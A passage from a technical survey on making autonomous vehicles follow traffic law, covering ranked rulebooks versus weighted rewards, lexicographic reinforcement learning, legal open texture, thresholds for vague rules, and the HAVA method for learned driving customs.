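| a: stop behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c: pass with enough room | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d: pass in a wider arc | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose "do not get blocked" ranks highest and "keep the path short" lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked relative to each other. Then b, c and d all beat a, because avoiding the blockage matters more than having a shorter path. Since c and d differ only in length, c beats d. Neither b nor c beats the other, because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and they tie on avoiding blockage, the only rule ranked above those two. The planner may choose either. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and if clearance ranks higher, it is c, d, b, a.

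Leaving some pairs of rules unranked lets countries and manufacturers start from a shared rulebook and complete it themselves. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference between trajectories: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of the same rank in a way that counts every violation, and adding a rule at the very bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse preferences, so a developer who inserts a traffic rule in the middle has to retest existing behaviour.

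### How weighted sums fail

Most reward functions instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose crossing a solid line has a weight of 10 and discomfort has a weight of 1. If staying in a lane full of potholes causes 11 units of discomfort, the penalty for staying is 11 and the penalty for crossing the line is 10. The policy therefore crosses the line for comfort, much as the Tesla did. If the weight for crossing were raised to 100, the policy would still cross once staying caused more than 100 units of discomfort.

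A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, with violations of 0 and 10, 6 and 6, or 10 and 0 on two rules. With equal weights of 1, the sum is 12 for the compromise and 10 for each extreme. With unequal weights, one of the extremes still has a lower sum than the compromise, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. Halder and colleagues list this among the known defects of weighted sums.

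Setting the weights very far apart reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) built a planner with four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights differ by orders of magnitude between tiers, but the researchers acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. The planner also squares each violation, so small ones add almost no penalty. With a weight of 1,000, a violation of 1 adds a penalty of 1,000, but a violation of 0.01 adds only 0.1.

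In 150 recorded traffic scenes, this planner complied with the safety and regulatory rules about as often on average as the human drivers in the recordings. Its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 percentage points lower, and it left the drivable surface more often, mainly in scenes where its path differed most from the human's. But it typically computes a plan in 28 milliseconds and records how far it relaxed each rule, which is useful to an auditor. An auditor should also check which rules are in each tier, because the gap to the vehicle ahead is in the lowest one, below comfort, although a German driver can lose their licence for tailgating.

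### Strict ranking and tolerance

Under a strict (lexicographic) ranking, no amount of comfort can justify crossing the line. But a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher rule, and measured quantities almost never tie exactly. Suppose a rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, and a narrow street leaves a car 1.20 metres if it stands still and 1.19 metres if it drives on. Standing still violates the rule by one centimetre less, so if clearance ranks above progress, the car stays where it is regardless of how long it holds up traffic.

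*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that learned policies are especially prone to this because their value estimates are noisy and fluctuate during training. It proposes a tolerance, so that two actions that differ by less than a set amount count as equal and the next objective decides between them. This creates a new problem, which can be illustrated with three actions and a tolerance of 0.20 metres.

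| Action | Clearance | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.20 m | 0 m |
| Creep forward | 1.05 m | 5 m |
| Drive on | 0.90 m | 20 m |

Creeping ranks above waiting because their clearances count as equal and creeping makes more progress. Driving on ranks above creeping for the same reason. But waiting ranks above driving on because it has 0.30 metres more clearance, which exceeds the tolerance. Each action ranks below another, so none is best. "Equal within tolerance" is not transitive, so pairwise comparisons no longer produce a preorder.

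The policy can still choose if it eliminates actions one objective at a time. It first eliminates driving on, because waiting beats it on clearance. It then compares waiting and creeping on progress, and the car creeps. But this choice depends on which other actions are available. If the car cannot wait, creeping and driving on count as equal on clearance, and the car drives on because that makes more progress. Removing waiting changes what the car does even though it would not have chosen to wait, so a test with a different set of actions may miss behaviour that occurs on the road.

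Halder and colleagues round violations to levels instead. Violations in the same level count as equal, which makes equality transitive. But if one level ends at 0.40 metres, violations of 0.39 and 0.41 metres fall into different levels, so a two-centimetre difference again outweighs all progress. Rounding can also reverse the original order of two trajectories, because trajectories in the same level are compared only on lower-ranked rules. In their tests on a simple mathematical problem, this error shrank as the number of levels grew.

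### A policy with one value estimate per objective

Some earlier work, including *Informed Reinforcement Learning*, built a ranked reward but combined it into one number for training. Abouelazm and colleagues keep the objectives separate. Their network takes a camera image and a laser scan and estimates each action's value for each of five objectives. In order of priority, these are safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), risk (near misses and insufficient clearance), lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each action is a target speed and a sideways offset from the middle of the lane, which a conventional planner turns into a path.

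The network represents each value estimate as a distribution of possible returns, described by its quantiles. To compare actions on one objective, the method builds an ideal profile from the best value that any action offers at each quantile. An action scores better the closer its quantiles are, on average, to this profile. Here is an example for safety with three equally likely outcomes.

| Action | Bad outcome | Middling outcome | Good outcome | Average return | Average distance from ideal |
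|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | −9 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2.33 |
| Wait | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1.33 |
| Ideal profile | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

Waiting wins by 1 point, which is also the difference between the two average returns. Under the published formula, the margin always equals this difference. No action exceeds the ideal at any quantile, so an action's distance from the ideal is the ideal's average minus its own, and the ideal's average cancels out when two actions are compared. The method therefore ranks actions by their average return, and a small chance of a serious crash counts only in proportion to its probability. The word "distributional" in the paper's title does not imply extra caution. Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a version that judged actions by their worst outcomes, but it did much worse, with a success rate of 22 percent in the densest traffic.

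Before comparing actions, the method rescales the estimates for each objective to the same spread. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore means a fifth of a standard deviation, which does not convert directly to centimetres or km/h.

The method then removes every action whose safety value is more than the tolerance below the best. It filters the remaining actions in the same way for risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order, so an action removed for a higher objective can't return by scoring well on a lower one. If several actions remain at the end, the policy picks one at random. Training uses the same filter. The estimate of how much progress an action will lead to is based only on next actions that pass the filters for the higher objectives. Otherwise it would include progress that the car could make only by cutting in front of someone.

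The researchers trained and tested the policies in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. They trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested it at three intersections not used in training. The table shows the results in the densest traffic.

| Method | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
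| Separate estimates, averaged | 39.1% | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| Risk and lane keeping unranked, tolerance 0.2 | 64.2% | 34.3% | 1.4% |

Ranking raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points over the ordinary weighted sum. Separate estimates alone did not help, since averaging them gave the lowest success rate in the table. The ranked policy's success rate also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 18. The policy still crashed in more than a third of the runs.

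The tolerance mattered as much as the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.4, the ranked policy was hardly better than the weighted sum and did worse than the larger network. The paper reports no value below 0.2, so a smaller tolerance might work better, but the experiment does not show how small the tolerance can get before the car starts to stand still. At 0.2, standing still was not a problem, since 99.7 percent of the ranked policy's runs ended in success, a collision or a departure from the road. When the researchers left the ranking out of training and used it only to choose actions, about 4 percent of runs ended in none of these ways, possibly because the car stopped and never crossed.

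None of the five objectives is a traffic rule, although lane keeping comes close. At an intersection without lights or signs, German drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but none of the objectives rewards this. A car that crosses safely by taking another driver's right of way counts as a success. The experiment is therefore evidence that ranking helps a policy learn, but not that the policy drives lawfully. Adding a legal rule would require another value estimate and a place in the order. Abouelazm and colleagues leave larger orders to future work and suggest that an external component could check compliance with traffic lights.

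### Ranked planning without learning

Motion planners used ranked or weighted rules long before learned policies did. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues considered a car that can reach its goal only by breaking rules such as "always travel in the right lane". Their algorithm finds a route to the goal that breaks the rules as little as possible, and they ran it on an autonomous city vehicle.

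The planner of Halder and colleagues applies the same idea to 12 ranked rules in signal temporal logic. It is meant to take over when an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule and repairing the plan has failed. It turns the ranking into a single number, which seems to contradict the argument against weights. In their example of a broken-down car, a collision has violation level 0 or 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The cost of a trajectory is

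32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

The worst trajectory without a collision gets 24 + 3 = 27 penalty points, fewer than the 32 for a collision. Weights can therefore encode a strict ranking if violations are measured in whole levels with a known maximum. The weights of 10 and 1 in the solid-line example would also work if discomfort could not exceed level 9.

The same trick does not work in reinforcement learning, because a policy maximizes an expected sum. A one-in-ten chance of a collision adds only 3.2 points to the expected cost, less than one level of lost progress. The cost can also become very large. With 31 levels for ten of the rules and one level for the other two, it can reach about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, while neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits. Estimating a separate value for each objective avoids the large numbers, but comparisons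 within each objective still rely on averages.

The planner does not need averages because it assumes that every other road user keeps a constant speed. If another driver brakes, a plan with collision level 0 may still end in a crash. The planner also has the foresight problem described earlier, because it plans only three seconds ahead.

A more direct method minimizes the violation of the highest rule, fixes that result as a limit, and then minimizes the violation of the next rule. On 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, this took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3 percent of cases, because few sampled trajectories met all the limits fixed so far. With the single number, the planner needed 0.38 seconds. The scenarios advance in 0.2-second steps, so a real car could not yet replan at every step. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) instead uses gradients to optimize five ranked rules,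 but has to smooth the collision and lane rules first.

How a planner measures rule violations can matter as much as how it ranks the rules. In one simulated scene, an ambulance came up behind the car at a busy intersection. When the measure combined the size and duration of each violation, the car moved aside and then returned to its lane. When it counted only duration, the car drove off the road and did not come back. If a car will be out of its lane for the whole plan anyway, a duration-only measure does not penalize it for going further out.

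### Who sets the order

Neither the ranked policy nor the ranked planner provides a way to check whether its ranking is right. Halder and colleagues rank staying in the lane above giving way at intersections, and both above the speed limit. A traffic lawyer might well rank giving way above staying in the lane.

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing the ranking of the rules changed which vehicle a car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because this path left more room to brake and lowered the speed of impact. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, it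 stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which avoided blame but made the impact harder.

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not choose such priorities, and that those concerning safety and liability belong in national or global regulations after a public debate. Their own cars used about 15 rules, but they estimate that covering the law fully in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and each pair might need a decision. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups, as they propose, leaves 66 pairs of groups to rank, plus the order within each group.

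Helou, Dusi and colleagues tested one such order against people's judgements in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenes and showed pairs of videos to 65 experienced North American drivers, who picked the more reasonable one. The drivers gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The car broke at least one of 14 rules in about 96 percent of the videos, so viewers mostly had to choose between violations.

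Experts had written a rulebook for these 14 rules without seeing the data. It could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because it left clearance on the left and on the right unranked. On the others, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for the median participant and 82.3 percent for a random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the answers. In one scene where the car had to hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian, the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, while 29 of 34 people chose the opposite. The rulebook prevents this error because it puts collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at the top.

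The crowd also rejected strict ranking in at least one case. In one video the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in another it drove slightly on the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks driving on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, so it rated the first video better. All 14 people who saw the pair preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest another form of tolerance, which is to ignore a violation of the higher rule if it stays below a threshold learned from data.

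These answers cover a narrow range of driving. The scenes contained no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, other road users did not react to the car, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. The researchers also asked which driving was more reasonable, not which was lawful. In one pair of videos with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the participants split 13 to 7, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the rulebook lacked a rule about giving way there. A survey can reveal a missing rule, but it cannot determine whether the pedestrian has the right of way.

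## Setting numbers for vague rules and accounting for driving customs

A ranking determines which rule a car gives up in a conflict, but the system must also determine whether the car is breaking a rule. This is hard to compute when the law uses words such as "suitable" or "unnecessary". Someone has to replace each of these words with a number or a test, and in most of the systems described so far, engineers did.

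### Open texture

Legal scholars call such rules open-textured. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because someone must first decide what "vehicle" means.

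In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the penumbra of unclear cases. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, lawmakers who ban cars to keep a park quiet have not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so someone has to make that choice when the case first comes up.

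Lawmakers could instead fix one meaning of "vehicle" for all cases. Hart accepts that this makes a rule more predictable, but it also settles cases the lawmakers have not foreseen, including some they would have wanted to exempt. Formalizing a traffic rule has the same effect. A predicate is either true or false in every scene, so whoever defines it decides all the debatable cases in advance, often without noticing them.

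A rule can give the wrong result even when its wording seems clearly to apply. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, retells an objection by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a group of patriots wanting to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but few people would apply the ban on vehicles to a monument. Similarly, a car on the back of a transporter is a vehicle, but nobody needs to keep a separate safe distance from it.

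Hart thinks some rules are more open than others. Precise rules work well where few circumstances would change anyone's mind, or where people mainly need to do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road. Where circumstances vary too much, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care". People may learn only afterwards, from a court, what the standard required of them, but training a policy requires knowing this beforehand.

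### Vague terms in traffic law

Dutch law requires drivers to stop at an amber light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 46 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² and 30 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². It can clearly stop from 60 metres away but not from 20. In between, whether the driver must stop depends on how hard a driver can reasonably be expected to brake, and perhaps on how close the vehicle behind is.

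German law forbids hard braking without a compelling reason. In their 2020 formalization of motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues replace this condition with a test of the traffic ahead. Under the corrected definition, braking harder than 2 m/s² is unnecessary whenever no vehicle is ahead in the same lane. Their plain-language version uses the word "obstacle", but the predicate checks only for vehicles. A car that brakes this hard for a deer on an empty motorway therefore breaks the formalized rule, although almost anyone would consider the deer a compelling reason.

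Always choosing the most cautious number can also cause problems. Google limited an early self-driving car to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and police in California stopped it for holding up a queue of traffic at 24 mph. State law forbids driving so slowly that it impedes the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety or required by law. A suitable speed therefore has both a lower and an upper bound, and the law gives no number for either.

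### Prakken's argument

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law by Prakken, a researcher in AI and law. Prakken discusses the Google car and argues that conforming to traffic law takes more than following encoded rules. He still finds most Dutch traffic rules concrete, because drivers need clear rules to coordinate with each other.

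Traffic law is hard to formalize partly because a few open-ended provisions affect all the others. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids causing danger on the road or impeding traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger. A program that contains every specific rule therefore still cannot determine whether a given rule applies in a particular situation.

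Under Dutch liability law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist has to pay unless the accident was due to force majeure. Courts seldom accept that defence, and almost never when the victim is a child under 14. They expect drivers to allow for cyclists who fail to give way or ride without lights. A car therefore also has to slow down for mistakes that no traffic rule lists, and how much it should slow down depends on the place. One court remarked that cycling without lights in the dark is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam.

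Prakken also points out that drivers weigh the law against other considerations. Many people accept a driver slightly exceeding the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all doing the same, or crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. He concludes that rules should guide an automated car's behaviour without wholly governing it.

He then compares three ways to build a law-abiding car, and finds a gap in each:

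- Engineers can try to make unlawful behaviour impossible, as the safety layers described earlier do. But they cannot foresee every situation the car will meet.
- The car's software can reason about the law while driving. Existing logics handle exceptions and priorities well, but they cannot recognize the need for an exception that nobody has programmed. Court decisions are too few and too inconsistent to fill the gap.
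- Engineers can train the car on examples, which gives no guarantee.

Prakken still wants a formal version of the law in all three cases, so that engineers can check the car's behaviour against it. He therefore objects only to treating encoded rules as complete.

### Answers to the argument

One answer is to encode the exceptions. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes work by Bhuiyan, who wrote Queensland's overtaking rules in a defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Bhuiyan tested whether the program could determine if overtaking was safe in simulated scenes, and had domain experts interpret the results. This approach handles only known exceptions, which Prakken already considers solvable, and the test depended on human judgement.

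*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) makes the more modest proposal that engineers document their assumptions in the four steps of German legal reasoning: they state the rule, define its terms, apply the definitions to the facts and draw the conclusion. If a court later disagrees, they can find the definition that caused the problem and change it. The paper does not claim that formalization guarantees compliance, because nobody can interpret undefined legal terms with the precision of the natural sciences, and legal scholars do not generally consider it permissible to formalize the law.

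Prakken partly answers this by arguing that a car needs only a policy that reliably stays within the meaning of a vague term, not the term's full meaning. For the amber light, a standard could require a car to stop whenever it can do so by braking at no more than 3 m/s². Prakken suggests that government and industry develop such standards together, possibly with insurers. Hart describes a similar technique in other fields, where a legislature requires a "safe system" of work and an agency specifies what that means for each industry.

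This answer is the most convincing because it leaves the choice of number to people with the authority to make it. But it works only for terms that apply to a recognizable kind of situation, such as an amber light. No list of standards could cover every way of causing danger under Article 5.

### A fixed number

The simplest way to make a vague term precise is to choose one number, ideally from a legal commentary or court judgments. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, gives the example of the German guideline that the following distance should be half the speedometer reading, and says the 2020 motorway rules use it. However, the safe-distance formula published with those rules does not contain the guideline and allows much shorter gaps. It is therefore worth tracing a threshold to its source before relying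 on it.

The rule against impeding traffic, R_G4, shows what can happen when the number has no legal source. Maierhofer and colleagues took the duty itself from the statute and a commentary. Unless a slow vehicle is ahead, the ego vehicle must "preserve flow", which they define as

(maximum speed) − (current speed) < 15 m/s

The maximum speed is the lowest of several limits, including the posted limit, the limit for the type of vehicle and the speed at which the vehicle can stop within its field of view. Where there is no posted limit, the formula uses a suggested speed of 36.66 m/s. Since 15 m/s is 54 km/h, the rule sets these minimum speeds:

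| Vehicle and road | Maximum speed | Complies above |
|---|---|---|
| Car, no posted limit | 132 km/h | 78 km/h |
| Car, limit of 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 46 km/h |
| Truck | 80 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Car, limit of 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 6 km/h |

A truck driving at 27 km/h on an empty motorway therefore complies, although it is plainly in the way. Where the limit is 50 km/h, even a stationary car counts as preserving the flow of traffic, and only the separate rule against stopping prohibits this.

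The formula can also flag the wrong vehicle. Suppose a truck drives at 77 km/h on a motorway without a posted limit, and a car follows it at the same speed. The truck does not count as slow because it is only 3 km/h below its maximum, but the car counts as impeding traffic because it is 55 km/h below its own. If both speed up to 80 km/h, the car is 52 km/h below its maximum and complies.

The threshold of 54 km/h is thus just large enough to let a car follow a truck driving at its speed limit. That may be why the researchers chose it, but the paper lists it only as a user-defined parameter. Nearly all the recorded drivers complied, so the data could not show whether the threshold is too lenient.

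A threshold of 40 percent of the maximum speed would be more sensible. The truck would then have to drive faster than 48 km/h, and a car on a road without a limit faster than 79 km/h. The formula should also compare the speed of the vehicle ahead with the ego vehicle's maximum speed, so that a car stuck behind a truck is excused for driving slowly. These changes would remove the absurd results above, but a court could still find 50 km/h too slow on an empty motorway.

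Anyone can check a drive against a fixed number, and the same drive always gets the same result. But the person who picks the number foresees only some of the cases it will apply to, which is the weakness Hart describes.

### A number that depends on the scene

The threshold can instead vary with the circumstances. Dagda and colleagues take this approach to Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code, which advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. Their check computes a desired speed as

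DS = min(SL_layout, SL_users, SL_weather, SL_visibility)

where each SL is a speed threshold for one aspect of the scene: the layout of the road, the road users nearby, the weather and the visibility. A program derives these thresholds from what a vision model detects in the camera image. The car violates the rule if it exceeds the lowest one.

The paper does not give values or sources for any of these thresholds. The researchers describe the equations as their own numerical interpretation of the Highway Code. Their trained policies obeyed the speed rule on icy roads in every test, but without the threshold for ice, a reader cannot tell whether they drove at 20 mph or 50 mph. Anyone judging such a system would need to know each threshold and the reason for it.

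The minimum also treats each hazard as if it were the only one. Dutch law offers a test that shows why this matters: a driver must always be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. With a view of s metres, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the highest permissible speed v satisfies

v·t + v²/(2a) = s

We assume that the reaction time is one second and that a car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on ice.

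| Conditions | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Dry road, fog with 50 m of visibility | 77 km/h |
| Ice, clear view of 200 m | 68 km/h |
| Ice and fog, 50 m of visibility | 33 km/h |

If an engineer used the first two results as the thresholds for visibility and weather, the minimum would allow 68 km/h on ice in fog. The car would need 200 metres to stop but could see only 50. To prevent this, the engineer would have to lower the ice threshold to 33 km/h, which is needlessly slow on a clear day. Dagda and colleagues' rule for following distance has the same weakness because it multiplies the normal distance by only the largest of several factors.

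The stopping test avoids this by combining visibility and grip in one equation. The speed rule of Maierhofer and colleagues includes a similar test, although they fixed the result at 50 m/s (180 km/h) in their evaluation. Someone still has to choose the reaction time and the deceleration, but an engineer can measure both. The test is less useful for other parts of a "suitable" speed. It cannot determine how much to slow down for children playing beside the road, because that depends on what they might do next.

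### A number learned from drivers

If the law requires what reasonable drivers do, engineers can measure that behaviour. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes work by Yu and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of lane changes to measure how much sideways movement typically interferes with another vehicle. The survey compares this to the way courts judge reasonableness by normal social behaviour. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) also proposes using large driving datasets to derive the "fuzzy thresholds" that a monitor needs but the regulations do not define.

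Data of this kind describe a range of behaviour, and someone still has to choose a threshold within it. Suppose half of all drivers who stop at amber lights brake harder than 2.5 m/s², and a tenth brake harder than 4 m/s². The data support both figures equally well, but at 50 km/h a threshold of 2.5 m/s² would require a car to stop if it is at least 52 metres from the line, while a threshold of 4 m/s² would require it to stop from 38 metres or more.

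Typical driving may also fall short of what the law requires. More than a third of the drivers recorded on German motorways broke even the lenient safe-distance rule. Prakken writes that Dutch courts apply the standard of a perfect driver to collisions between motor vehicles, so driving like the median motorist could still lead to liability. Learned thresholds are therefore most useful where the law defers to ordinary practice, such as on how abruptly a car may change lanes before it disturbs others.

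### A language model that reads the law on the road

The most flexible method leaves the decision until the car meets the situation. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system in which a language model searches a regional database of laws, driving manuals and court precedents for the rules that apply to the car's current situation. After the car crosses a border, the system could retrieve the local law. When a law changes, the operator would update the database without retraining the policy.

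Using a language model to interpret vague rules during driving comes closest to what a judge does, but the model has less time. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists delay as a serious problem, along with the gap between the general meaning of words and the exact geometry of a trajectory. In the *SanDRA* experiments, GPT-4o took more than five seconds to answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds. Newer or smaller models may be faster, but the gap between words and trajectories would remain. A court judgment that a driver went too fast in fog rarely states what speed would have been right, so the model has to supply the number.

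The model may also supply a different number the next time. If the threshold changes between two identical scenes, a monitor cannot check a car against it, and an engineer cannot test it in advance. It would be safer to have the model propose thresholds before the car drives, with the legal texts behind them, and have a lawyer approve each one. The car would then drive with fixed or scene-dependent numbers, and the system would be less flexible in new situations.

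### Customs that fill gaps in the rules

Drivers also follow many customs that are not written in any statute, such as how quickly to pull away from a junction. Other customs clarify what a written duty requires in practice. For example, every driver must obey the police, but drivers often need to know how officers usually work to understand what they want.

A driverless Waymo robotaxi mishandled a traffic break on 6 November 2026. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its patrol cars on a freeway so that debris could be cleared, which is a routine manoeuvre. The robotaxi approached the stopped vehicles and tried to get around them, edging towards an opening near the patrol cars. Officers closed the gap, and the robotaxi went back into line. The Highway Patrol confirmed the sequence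 of events.

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators banned the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways that month after this and other incidents. Waymo then recalled the cars through a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. The reports do not explain why the software moved the car. But the drivers around it understood without a sign that they had to wait, and a car programmed to give some weight to their behaviour might have waited too.

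The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they were not programmed to handle as the company expands to more cities. Programmers, like the lawmakers Hart discusses, cannot foresee every situation their rules will have to cover.

### HAVA: written rules first, learned customs second

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with customs learned from data. The written rules cover safety and law, and they are mandatory. A program uses them to compute the actions allowed in each state, and if the policy chooses any other action, the program replaces it with the closest allowed one. A model trained on recorded behaviour supplies the customs, or social norms, by predicting which actions people would consider normal. The policy may violate these norms, but doing so reduces its reward.

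The size of the reduction depends on a number between 0 and 1 called the reputation, w. At each step, the method measures the distance d between the chosen action and the nearest action that each set of norms permits. It converts each distance into a score:

alignment = max((τ − d)/τ, 0)

The tolerance τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. With a tolerance of 1 km/h, a speed 0.4 km/h outside the normal range scores 0.6. The lower of the two scores, δ, limits the new reputation w′:

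w′ = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A violation therefore lowers the reputation at once, while good behaviour restores it gradually. Recovery is slowest when the reputation is near zero, because eʷ − 1 is then also near zero. Recovery is faster with a larger α. A ruined reputation takes 4 steps to recover with α = 10, 15 with α = 0.5 and 45 with α = 0.1.

The reputation then scales the task reward r:

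- If r is positive, the policy receives w′·r.
- If r is negative, it receives r·(2 − w′), so a reputation of zero doubles the loss.

The policy observes its reputation as part of the state. As with a reward machine, this provides the information about the past that affects the reward.

A small example shows how α affects the return from breaking a custom. An agent crosses a grid of 49 squares, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 at the goal, and custom forbids walking on the lawn. With α = 10, the most direct route across the lawn has a return of 86, against 67 for the route around it, because the agent recovers its reputation before it reaches the goal. With α = 1.2, recovery takes nine steps, the return of the direct route drops to −8, and the route around the lawn becomes the best of the three that the researchers compared.

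The penalty for a violation thus depends on what the agent would have earned while its reputation recovers, not on how much the violation bothers anyone. In the driving experiment below, a car earns at least 10 points for every two metres it covers and otherwise loses 1 point per step. A car that cuts off another driver on the open road would forfeit many of those rewards, while one that does so just before a long wait would lose only 1 extra point per step.

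### The junction experiment

Varys and colleagues tested HAVA in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car must cross a junction from west to east, where a vehicle from the north has priority. The crossing takes about 22 seconds, or 220 decisions, each of which raises, lowers or maintains the car's speed. The reward grows with speed, so it favors breaking any norm that slows the car down.

The mandatory norms were a speed limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's driving model, which makes each vehicle give way and drive as fast as it can without causing an accident. The social norms described how drivers normally accelerate and brake. To learn them, the researchers trained a model to predict the lowest and highest normal speed at each moment. They set the tolerance τ to 1 km/h. They also trained policies with each set of norms alone to find out what it contributes.

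| Norms | Steps to finish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217 to 225 | stop for the vehicle with priority |
| Both sets, α = 0.1 | 225 | stops, much like the human drivers |
| Both sets, α = 0.5 or 10 | about 200 | crosses faster than the human drivers |
| Written norms only | about 150 | accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | slows down, then crosses without giving way |

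With both sets of norms and α = 0.1, the policy's speed differed from the normal range by 0.8 km/h on average, with a median of zero. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no significant difference between the policy and the human drivers (p = 0.42). The p-value for each one-sided policy was practically zero.

The policy with only written norms obeyed every rule in the simulation but drove aggressively, because no rule limited its acceleration. This supports the claim that legal driving can still be unacceptable to others. The policy with only learned norms accelerated like a person, but it also copied the speeding in its training data and ignored the other vehicle's priority. It gave driving through the junction no more weight than any other departure from normal speeds.

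The second comparison is less fair than it looks because the researchers switched off the simulator's safety checks and crash detection along with the written norms, so a collision had no consequences. Even a basic driving policy is normally penalized for crashing. The result shows that learned customs cannot replace safety rules, but not how a data-driven policy with a crash penalty would compare with HAVA.

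The "human" drivers are also simulated, using the same driving model that supplies the mandatory norms, with varied top speeds and accelerations. The policy therefore learned a range of speeds that the researchers had programmed, and the experiment provides no evidence about real customs. The p-value of 0.42 means only that the test detected no difference between the policy and the simulated drivers, which does not prove that they drive alike. Varys and colleagues also tried several values of α before finding one that produced this match.

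HAVA cannot distinguish good customs from bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that the policy may adopt antisocial behaviour from the data if the written rules allow it. For example, if the data contain tailgating and the safe-distance rule permits a gap of 11 metres at motorway speed, the policy can tailgate without losing any reputation.

HAVA also has a problem where custom contradicts the law. Suppose everyone drives at 58 to 65 km/h where the limit is 50. HAVA keeps the car at or below 50, as intended, but that is at least 8 km/h outside the learned range, so the car's reputation drops to zero and stays there. The car then gets no reward for its progress on that road, even though it has no other lawful option. By the researchers' definition, a policy has to obey only the written norms in states where no action satisfies both the written and the learned norms. Their reward formula lacks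 this exception, but they could easily add it by ignoring the learned norms wherever those norms permit nothing lawful.

### When local drivers break the law

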